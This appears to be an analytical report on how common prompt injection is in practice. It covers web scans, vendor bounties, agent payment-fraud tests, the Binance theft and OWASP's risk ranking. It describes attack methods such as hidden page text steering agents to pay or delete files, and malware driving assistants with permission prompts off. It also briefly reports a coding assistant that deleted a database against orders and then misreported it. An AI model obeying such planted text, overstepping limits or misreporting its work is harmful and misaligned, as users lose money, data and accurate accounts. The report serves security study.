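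These attacks are proofs of concept, and GitHub limits their reach by default because it withholds secrets from workflows triggered by outsiders' pull requests. The vendors' responses were narrow. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and blocked only the command Guan had used. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's prompt. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then paid $500. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so CVE counts omit all three flaws.

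Two weeks after Guan's disclosure, Microsoft reported a related gap in Claude Code Action, the component Cline had used. Anthropic had hidden secrets from the commands that Claude ran, but Claude's file-reading tool could still read them. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files by 5 May.

Microsoft's researchers had started looking because they saw strangers attempting such injections in public repositories. In one case, someone hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. In another, someone used a copy of a large documentation project and disguised the instructions as a feature request. The agent there proposed a change containing code that would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes this person was testing which attacks work before using or disclosing them. It doesn't say how many attempts it found.

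## Searching the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems

Microsoft's researchers saw strangers planting instructions in GitHub repositories. Attackers can also plant them on ordinary web pages, where browsing agents may read them and researchers can count them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the public web for such instructions, which it ran to find out what real attackers were trying to achieve.

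### Google's scan of Common Crawl

Google's staff used Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. Most of these pages are static, such as blogs and forums. The archive lacks most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

The search began with software that picked out pages containing well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's model Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the results.

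Most of the raw matches were false positives, because papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use. Some pages are hard to classify even by hand. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a dozen real injections and opens with a genuine instruction to AI agents not to obey them.

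An injection may fool a model used to sort the matches, a risk that AgentDojo avoids by design. Google doesn't say whether people also checked passages that Gemini had dismissed.

The injections that remained mostly fell into six categories:

- **Pranks:** One page contained invisible text to make an assistant change its tone.
- **Guidance for summaries:** Some authors wanted assistants to add relevant context for readers. Google considers this benign.
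- **Search promotion:** Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors, in one case with text that marketing software seemed to have written.
- **Deterring AI readers:** Many sites simply asked AI systems to stay away. One tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.
- **Data theft:** Google found a small number of attempts, and the example it gives is a website author's experiment.
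- **Destruction:** Several sites had commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to work.

Google's most important finding was that attackers had not adopted, at scale, the many exfiltration methods that researchers published in 2025. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists disclosures about coding agents on four consecutive days in August 2025, including several ways to steal secrets from an agent called Devin. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google, which had not reported any hijacked agents.

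### A 32% rise from an unknown base

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published neither count, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

The difference matters because small counts fluctuate more relative to their size. If cases appear independently, the typical random difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum. For 25 and 33 that is √58, or about 7.6, so a rise of 8 could easily be chance. For 2,500 and 3,300 it is about 76, so chance would almost never produce a rise of 800.

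One person can put the same text on every page of a site, though, and Google doesn't say whether it counted pages, sites or distinct texts, so a single large site might account for the whole rise. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. The figure is some evidence that malicious injections were becoming more common, but it doesn't show how common they are, how many people plant them or whether any of them work.

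### Eight pages in a million

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million searched. Matches came from 999 hosts, but only 285 of those had confirmed injections.

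The team found another 3,312 injections through two search engines that scan internet addresses directly, bringing the total to 15,387. Only 13 were attempts to steal data, and nine of those were aimed only at the developer's instructions. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make a model produce garbage such as random numbers. In addition, 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI system that fills in a form to include a certain word. Some injections had more than one purpose.

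In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. Most of them were apparently trying to keep AI systems from copying their pages. The team found copies of some pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the texts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text of a page obeyed most often, at 8%, probably because removing the formatting also removed the signs that the passage was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so these rates don't indicate how often an agent would send money or delete files.

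Later scans also found few explicit attacks. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The scan covered 217 million responses and found headers aimed at AI agents on 7,959 sites, but only 30 were injection attempts. Signals Corps, the security company that published this work, followed it a week later with a scan of llms.txt files, in which websites give guidance to AI systems. It found two injection attempts across 113,457 sites.

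Khodayari and colleagues had found 5,408 header injections by site operators in Common Crawl, far more than 30. They searched more than five times as many addresses and counted every header that contained one of their phrases as an injection. Different definitions probably account for much of the remaining gap. If a header forbids AI systems to use a page, one study may count it as an injection and another as an ordinary notice.

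### What four security companies counted

Four companies that sell protection against such attacks published their own evidence in 2026. Unit 42's article appeared on 3 March. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presented Forcepoint's findings in April, the same week that Google published its own. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* was out by early July, and Check Point Research published its *AI Security Report 2026* on 14 July.

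| Company | What it counted | Amount | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42) | Injections on web pages seen by its systems | 12 described, total unpublished | None |
| Forcepoint | Live pages with one of four phrases | 10 | None |
| Zscaler | Campaigns by apparent criminals | 2 | Only in its own tests |
| Check Point | Long malicious texts among prompts seen by its systems | Nearly 1% of prompts in May | The figure covers detections only |

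Unit 42 reports that 28.6% of the injections it saw were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. It graded severity by what each injection's author apparently wanted, because it had little information about which techniques worked. As a result, a one-line request to "delete your database" counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database.

The most elaborate case Unit 42 found was a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount. Its author had hidden 24 injections in the page to try to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The injections used different techniques, and some were labelled in the code. Unit 42 called this the first reported attack of its kind but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

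Several of Forcepoint's ten examples look like jokes, although Sewani writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection across the web. One contains a request for a poem about corn, another would fill a summary with the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". The page with a request for an API key also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual target in hacking contests, so the page may well be part of a puzzle.

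Sewani also takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but they found no evidence of coordination. People copying a famous phrase would also produce repeated wording.

Forcepoint's and Unit 42's lists both include a page with a request to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding the companies' examples together would count that page twice.

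### Payment fraud aimed at agents and people

Zscaler has the best evidence of criminals using prompt injection on the web to make money. One site posed as documentation for a Python library, and its owner had filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. An agent trying to finish a programming task could treat the payment as another step, much as GPT-5 often did with planted instructions in the INFUSE benchmark.

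Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on any of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was at risk. This was a laboratory test of a real attack on an agent with unusually few restrictions, though Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact".

It is not known whether the scam has ever earned money from an agent. The site also accepted cryptocurrency, and its wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the amount the site requested. Human visitors saw the same offer, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated incident entry, describes the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler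 doesn't report any losses.

Zscaler traced the fake documentation to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of these sites, a shop selling running shoes, had already appeared in Unit 42's March article as a separate case. At least part of a larger operation was therefore online before Google published its scan, and an analyst who looked at one page at a time could easily have mistaken it for another experiment.

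The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the fake address as authoritative. No model accepted it when the real site was also in the input. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent could therefore defend against this kind of fraud with little effort by looking up a known address before judging an unknown one.

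### Check Point's fivefold rise

Check Point detected about five times as many long malicious texts in May 2026 as in March, and they made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May. The rate of short malicious texts stayed roughly the same. Check Point suspects that indirect injection caused the increase, because prompts that include documents, web pages or tool results tend to be long, while attacks typed by a person are usually short.

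That is a reasonable inference, but Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a page promoting the report, presents it as a measurement in the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The full report says that agents were processing larger blocks of outside text, which could also explain the rise, because longer prompts give a detector more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one paragraph in 10,000. If the typical long prompt grew from 10 paragraphs to 50, the share of these prompts wrongly flagged would rise from about 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold increase even with no new attacks.

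Check Point also cites the academic scan and Forcepoint's ten cases to support its conclusion. Its own detections are new evidence, but treating all three reports as separate confirmation would count some of the evidence twice.

### Tools for sale to criminals

Public pages may show what criminals are preparing only after a delay. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported on 30 July that the security company Proofpoint had seen people on closed criminal forums developing and selling tools for indirect injection. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also reported in August that criminals were developing such tools to target AI agents.

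An advertisement suggests that a seller expects customers, but it isn't evidence that the product works. For example, sellers recently promoted "dark" chatbots as AI without safety rules. According to Check Point, that market grew and then shrank as buyers found the products technically weak, and most serious criminals went back to ordinary commercial models. Sophos, another security company, saw more forum posts seeking AI specialists, including prompt engineers, from January 2026, but only a limited number of criminals using generative AI in their tools.

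Still, a working tool sold for $150 a month would matter even if its methods were old. Someone who couldn't have devised an attack could use one that once took a researcher weeks to develop.

### Why most of the attacks are crude

According to Google, these attacks were unsophisticated because attackers considered indirect injection exotic and difficult, and because an AI system that obeyed the injected instructions often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects this to change, because newer systems can do more and attackers are using agents to automate their work.

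The payment scam in Zscaler's test gives a rough idea of what an attacker might earn. If 10,000 agents read the fake documentation, 1% of them can pay without asking anyone, and 15% of those do so (about the share of models that paid in the test), the attacker earns $45. People may still try this because a web page costs little to publish, but such low earnings give them little reason to spend weeks on a better version. Earnings would grow quickly if more people let agents spend money unsupervised.

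Stealing data through a public page is also harder because the attacker doesn't know which agent will read the page or what that agent can access. The EchoLeak researchers, by contrast, designed their email for one product. Vendors often block an attack when researchers publish it, so a 2025 attack copied onto a web page may work only on products that nobody has updated.

Criminals also have easier options than planting instructions on a web page and waiting for an agent with a useful key to visit. Check Point reports that conventional weaknesses in the servers and software around AI models are among the most actively exploited. A flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, exposed about 300,000 servers and let attackers extract prompts and keys with a few requests.

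The better attacks may also be in places that a web crawl doesn't reach. Check Point Research reported in May on phishing emails with invisible text intended to evade AI-powered filters. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* describes malware containing a message meant to make AI security tools classify it as harmless, though this attempt failed. Microsoft found businesses using links in emails to plant notes in assistants' memories. Public websites can also hide attacks from a crawler by detecting AI agents and showing the poisoned version of a page only to them, as *A Whole New World* (2025) describes.

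The searches were also more likely to find crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched mainly for phrases that do this. Google and Forcepoint also started from well-known phrases. All three searches would probably have missed text in plain office English, like the EchoLeak email.

The academic count supports Google's finding that serious data theft is scarce on public pages, and poor returns and easier alternatives are good explanations for this. Neither scan shows that attackers can't mount more effective attacks. The person who probably broke into Cline's build system through its sorting agent put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, chose a target whose permissions were public, and needed only one agent to read the title.

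## The Binance theft and other misuse of AI tools without prompt injection

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Nine days earlier, they had used one of the company's own AI tools to get into two engineers' computers. The thieves already controlled an employee's computer when they used the tool, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that a model mistook data for an instruction. If the theft counted as prompt injection, it would be by far the most expensive case on record.

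### From a tampered installer to the wallets

Most of what is known comes from Binance's report of 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems was looking for a popular AI coding tool. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the engineer installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. A person familiar with the incident, cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), said the attackers had advertised the malicious version, so it appeared above the real one in search results. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues on the wallet team.

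In September the attackers used a genuine recruitment site to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer had separate interviews with a supposed HR representative and the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist, then downloaded a coding test onto a Binance computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two more engineers, the one they had targeted in June and a software engineer who worked on wallets. On the first engineer's system they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's systems.

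On 29 October the attackers logged in to the wallet software engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the June engineer, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. Binance's preliminary finding was that this gave them access to its wallet-signing service. Every cryptocurrency payment needs a digital signature made with the wallet's private key, and a signing service produces these signatures on request so that other programs don't have to handle the key. Anyone whose requests the service accepts can move money without stealing the key. Binance wrote in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it had found no evidence of a leaked key.

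The attackers then used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. They had the signing service delegate partial control of a Binance wallet to their own contract. The Straits Times reported that suspending withdrawals couldn't stop all the transfers and that Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the permissions. The attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in the first four minutes and made their last transfer nearly four hours later. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen, and promised to repay its customers. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement.

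### What Binance has disclosed about the AI tool

The accounts of Binance's report contain few facts about the tool. It was internal, and the attackers used it on 20 October together with the job-seeking engineer's computer, gaining control of two more engineers' systems. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes a passage in which Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

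These accounts don't give the tool's name, the model behind it or the systems it could reach. They also leave open whether it was an agent that could run commands or a chatbot that only answered questions. The attackers might have given it instructions, changed its software or exploited an ordinary bug in it.

Binance's two descriptions of the tool point in slightly different directions, since someone can use a tool without compromising it. At least three explanations fit them:

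- The attackers gave the tool orders from the engineer's computer, and it had enough access to carry them out on colleagues' machines.
- They altered the tool, or something it distributed, so that colleagues who used it ran malicious code.
- They planted text in shared documents or code, and colleagues' assistants obeyed it.

The third possibility would be indirect prompt injection, even though the attackers were already inside the company. No published evidence supports it or rules it out. The first possibility is the simplest reading of the timeline. In that reading, the attackers took over an employee's computer and gained the employee's access to the tool. A request sent from that computer would look like the employee's own, so a model that carried it out would have correctly identified the instruction and been mistaken only about who sent it.

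Even on that reading, it is unclear whether the engineer could already reach the two colleagues' systems without the tool. If so, the tool only saved the attackers some effort. If not, the tool had more access than the person using it, and Binance had built an ordinary confused deputy. Programmers can fix that by making the tool check its user's permissions, whether or not it contains a language model. The signing service also carried out the attackers' requests because they had reached it from a trusted position, and it would be odd to describe that as a failure to separate instructions from data.

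Some press coverage gives the tool a larger role than the evidence supports. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by describing hackers who used the AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The article later limits the tool's role to the two developers' systems. The attackers needed nine more days, a deployment token and access to the signing service to reach the wallets.

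In its statement of 30 October, Binance promised a detailed technical post-mortem once the investigation was complete, but it described the contents of its 3 November report as initial findings. Bulusu (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, that the exchange had hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security procedures. No public findings from the three firms had appeared by early December, and a review of procedures might not cover what happened on 20 October. The only account of the AI tool therefore comes from Binance, which built the tool or chose to use it.

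### Which defences would have helped

Whether a prompt injection defence would have helped depends on which explanation is right. The table compares the first explanation, in which the attackers posed as the employee and gave orders to the tool, with the third, in which they planted text for colleagues' assistants to read.

| Defence | Orders given as the employee | Text planted for colleagues' assistants |
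|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Irrelevant, because the order comes from the user's account | Some help |
| A classifier that checks documents for injected text | Irrelevant, because there is no document | Some help, until the attackers reword the text |
| Asking the user to confirm risky actions | Little help, because the attackers can confirm | Helps if the colleague reads the request |
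| Approval by a second person, checked outside the model | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on which systems the tool can reach | Helps | Helps |
| Logs of the tool's actions that someone reviews | Might have exposed the attackers before 29 October | Same |

The first two defences most directly address instruction-data confusion, and they would do nothing against someone typing at an employee's keyboard. A model might refuse a plainly harmful request, but that depends on training against misuse. Harm is also hard to recognise in a request to connect to a colleague's machine when it seems to come from an engineer whose job involves such work.

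Permission limits would help in both cases because they don't depend on the model identifying who is asking. An approval check like the one in NetInjectBench would help for the same reason, provided the attackers can't also get into the approver's account. A confirmation box can work well against an injected email when the real user is at the computer, but it is a much weaker safeguard when the computer itself is compromised.

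Most of the other measures that could have stopped this theft have nothing to do with AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said that nobody should run unvetted code on a work computer. A coding test should be run in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal didn't know whether that happened at Binance. A company could remove this incentive by promising in advance not to punish employees who report fake interviews.

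Binance's announced response was mostly conventional. It rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It also promised to spend more on AI-enabled detection, which is different from restricting what its own AI tools may do.

### Amazon Q and Nx

Segal called the Binance theft the first large publicly documented incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. It may be the first with losses on this scale, but attackers had already tried to use other people's AI tools in the summer of 2025.

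In July 2025 an intruder put malicious code into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. The intruder exploited a token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system, and Amazon shipped the altered extension to customers as an official release. The code was meant to start Amazon's AI agent on the customer's computer with a prompt to delete the customer's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error kept the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected.

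The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. When a developer installed the package, a script searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found an AI assistant such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it started the assistant with the usual permission requests switched off and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The malware then uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The script already ran with the developer's permissions, so the attackers did not need the assistant for access, but it let them describe what they wanted in English instead of programming every search.

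The Nx attackers had got their publishing token through the title of a pull request on GitHub, much as the Cline thief probably began with the title of an issue. But no model read the Nx title. A workflow pasted it into a command, and the computer ran part of the title as code, the same mistake that makes SQL injection possible.

Neither case should count as prompt injection, although both involve a prompt written by an attacker. The Nx script ran as the user and gave its prompt through the channel meant for the user's instructions, so there was no passage that the assistant should have read without obeying. A loose reading of the definition would include the script, because an assistant that obeys it treats an attacker's text as the user's instruction. But that reading would also include any malware that starts an AI assistant, and would lead companies to buy filters that can't stop such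 malware.

### A test for classifying incidents

Three questions separate most cases:

1. Who wrote the text that the model followed?
2. What could that person already do without the model?
3. Did the model mistake material it was meant to work on for a command?

An incident is clearly prompt injection if the model took an instruction from material it was only supposed to read, and the instruction came from someone without the authority to give it. If the attacker had already taken over the user's computer or the developer's code, and the prompt arrived as an ordinary instruction, the incident is misuse of an AI tool after a conventional compromise.

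| Case | Who wrote the text | What they could already do | Did the model mistake data for a command? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers posing as outsiders | Send an email | Yes | Prompt injection |
| Slack AI | Researchers posing as a workspace member | Post in public channels | Yes | Prompt injection |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Businesses | Publish a link | No, the text arrived as the user's message | Borderline |
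| Amazon Q | An intruder | Change the extension's code | No, and the code failed to run | Tampered software |
| Nx | Malware authors | Run programs as the user | No | Malware that used an AI tool |
| Binance | Unknown, if there was any text | Control an employee's computer | Unknown | Intrusion that involved an AI tool |

An attack can be prompt injection even if the attacker already has some access. The attacker in the Slack demonstration had an account in the workspace but no access to the victim's private channel. The second question is therefore whether the attacker gained anything new because the model followed their instructions.

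The buttons are the hardest case to classify. The business behind a button has no authority over the visitor's assistant but gains some through the text, so it makes sense to count the buttons as prompt injection, even though the model correctly identifies which text is the instruction.

The tool's inputs and actions from 20 October would probably show whether prompt injection was one step in the $6.3 billion Binance theft. If the commands came from the engineer's account, the theft was a misuse of AI tools without prompt injection, like Nx. It would count as prompt injection if a colleague's assistant followed instructions in a planted document.

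## Why prompt injection ranks first among experts and twelfth in incident records

Anyone compiling statistics on AI incidents would have to guess the cause of the Binance theft or leave it blank. The same is true of many smaller cases. In August 2026, OWASP for the first time checked its ranking of the risks to applications built on language models against thousands of public records. The practitioners it surveyed ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records.

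### How OWASP combined a vote with incident records

Earlier editions of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* relied on the judgement of people who work in the field. For the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, the project also collected 7,714 records. They came from four public sources, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a post by project co-lead Rock Lambros. Three (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) list software vulnerabilities, and the fourth, AIAAIC, collects cases of harm and controversy involving AI. Project co-founder Steve Wilson said in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk.

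The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing. These four risks show how differently the two compared:

| Risk | Meaning | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, twelfth in the records |
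| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 2 | 2 | Full agreement |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on a false answer | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the records |

OWASP must either have combined scores that reflect how far ahead each risk was, or used judgement to keep prompt injection first. A weighted average of the two rankings would have given prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, which is worse than any risk that came third or better in both, as sensitive information disclosure almost certainly did. Invicti writes that prompt injection stayed first mainly because of a "defense effect", OWASP's theory that security teams stop many of the attacks that would otherwise appear in the records.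 If so, OWASP used the theory to help decide the ranking as well as to explain it.

The expert ranking may also rest on few votes. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the list, but Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. In a survey that small, two or three changed answers could swap the ranks of neighbouring risks. Prompt injection's first place is probably more reliable, because it also came first in the two earlier editions.

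### What a kappa of 0.20 means

Lambros summarises the agreement between the survey and the records with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

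Suppose practitioners call 10 of 20 risks serious, and 10 of the 20 are common in the records. Six risks are on both lists and six are on neither, so the two sources agree on 12 of the 20, or 60%. Two lists picked at random would agree on 50% on average, with 25% of the risks on both and 25% on neither. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, the value Lambros reports. In this example, that means two more agreements than the 10 expected by chance.

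The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57. In the example, that would mean agreement on about 8 to 16 of the 20 risks. Agreement between the practitioners and the records could therefore be slightly below chance or quite strong. Lambros says that reporting the 0.20 alone would imply a precision "nobody has earned". The more usual 95% interval would be wider, from roughly −0.24 to 0.64.

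The width of the interval suggests that OWASP compared few items, despite the 6,639 classified records. The 20 risks in the example would by themselves produce a 90% interval of about −0.16 to 0.56, almost the same as the real one. Lambros doesn't explain how many items OWASP compared, or how it turned its rankings into the categories that kappa requires. If there were few items, collecting thousands more incidents would hardly narrow the interval.

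Kappa usually measures agreement between two people who have labelled the same things. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 for two team members who sorted the same 100 GitHub security advisories into OWASP's 2025 categories. OWASP instead compared two different things, how much practitioners worry about a risk and how often it appears in public records. These can reasonably differ, just as an airline can rank a crash above lost luggage although its records contain far more lost luggage.

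Kappa also measures agreement across the whole list, so a higher value wouldn't have explained why prompt injection came first in one ranking and twelfth in the other.

### What the records count

Three of the four sources for what OWASP (2026) calls "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" are catalogues of flaws, and a catalogued flaw may never have harmed anyone. Lambros doesn't say how many records came from each source, so it is unclear whether prompt injection's twelfth place mostly reflects how often researchers report it or how often attackers succeed with it.

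Other collections use the word "incident" just as broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public dataset of 7,725 entries. According to its description on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, an incident can be a real attack, a published vulnerability, a researchers' demonstration or a finding from a security test. The dataset also has an entry for each test in a program that scans models for weaknesses. It is close to OWASP's collection in size and uses the same four sources among many others, but the two may not be the same collection.

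OWASP also publishes more selective quarterly lists of notable cases. OWASP (2026) says its round-up for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April, isn't meant to be exhaustive. The news site Claw Times counts eight incidents in it, including a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit development. The attackers were giving the tools instructions directly, so this was misuse of AI, not prompt injection. The second-quarter list has six cases, which OWASP also describes as a selection. These lists are useful for learning how attacks work, but they can't be used to estimate how common any type of attack is.

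A headline based on another OWASP publication seems to contradict the twelfth place. Help Net Security published *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* in June 2026, less than two months before the new ranking. Both could be right, because the headline is about agents, while the ranking covers every kind of application built on a language model. But one of the article's examples involved no attacker. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database after the user had told it to change nothing, then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. OWASP's point was that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions, but in a count of incidents the case belongs under excessive agency.

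Many real attacks fit several categories. The Cline theft probably began with prompt injection. The theft was possible because the developers had let the agent run any command, which is excessive agency, and it ended with an unauthorised software release, which is a supply chain risk. If each record can have only one label, classifiers may well base it on the outcome, because victims can usually describe the outcome more confidently than the cause. Neither Lambros nor Invicti says whether OWASP's classifiers could give a record several labels.

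Shifat and colleagues assigned more than one category to 37 of their 100 advisories. Supply chain risks came first with 44%, followed by excessive agency with 20% and prompt injection with 18%. Prompt injection therefore ranked third out of ten, far above its twelfth place in OWASP's records, but the comparison is rough. Shifat and colleagues sampled only open-source software, whereas OWASP's records also included a database of AI harms, many of which don't involve attackers. That database may also help to explain why misinformation ranked so much higher in the records than in a survey of security practitioners.

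MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. It finds that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels are probably wrong and that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

### Whether strong defence explains the low count

OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection. It says fewer successful attacks therefore reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

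This is probably true of some companies, but it has problems as a general explanation. Programmers have known about SQL injection for decades and have a reliable remedy, yet the flaw appears 11 times in the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected. Cross-site scripting, an equally familiar flaw in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, appears 19 times. Attention to a type of flaw can raise its count, because more researchers look for it and know how to report it.

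Researchers who look for prompt injection keep finding it in products with weak defences. Most of the exploitable GitHub workflows that Wang and colleagues found had gone unreported because nobody had looked for them.

The explanation is also hard to disprove with the data OWASP used. Many recorded attacks would have confirmed that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP takes the small number recorded as a sign that it is dangerous but defenders are holding it off. Testing the explanation would require counting the attempts that defences stopped. If OWASP is right, security teams' logs should contain many serious failed attempts, and companies that spend little on defence should suffer more successful attacks than similar companies that spend more.

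### Flaws that don't fit a catalogue

Lambros puts more weight on the mismatch between prompt injection and the CVE format. There is often no affected version to name, no patch to install and no vendor that accepts that anything is wrong. For example, OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory as a safety issue rather than a vulnerability, and Slack at first said the behaviour PromptArmor had reported was intended.

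The mismatch is only partial, because some prompt injections do get CVEs. EchoLeak did, and *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) cites several others, including one for the code editor Cursor. But such an entry may describe only the faulty code around the model. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software. Its advisory correctly lists a code injection flaw, using a standard catalogue of programming mistakes, but has no field for recording that the attack worked through the model's prompt templates.

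The advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to search for terms such as "gpt" and "langchain", then review all 133 affected packages by hand. They found that 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages unrelated to language models. A search like this can also miss an attack if the person who wrote the advisory mentioned only the coding mistake.

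### Repairs that customers never hear about

A vendor that fixes installed software has to tell customers to update, and a CVE helps it do so, but the vendor of an online assistant can change its own servers without telling anyone. None of the three vendors in the "Comment and Control" case assigned a CVE. Volunteers who maintain open-source packages often publish advisories on GitHub, where anyone can count them.

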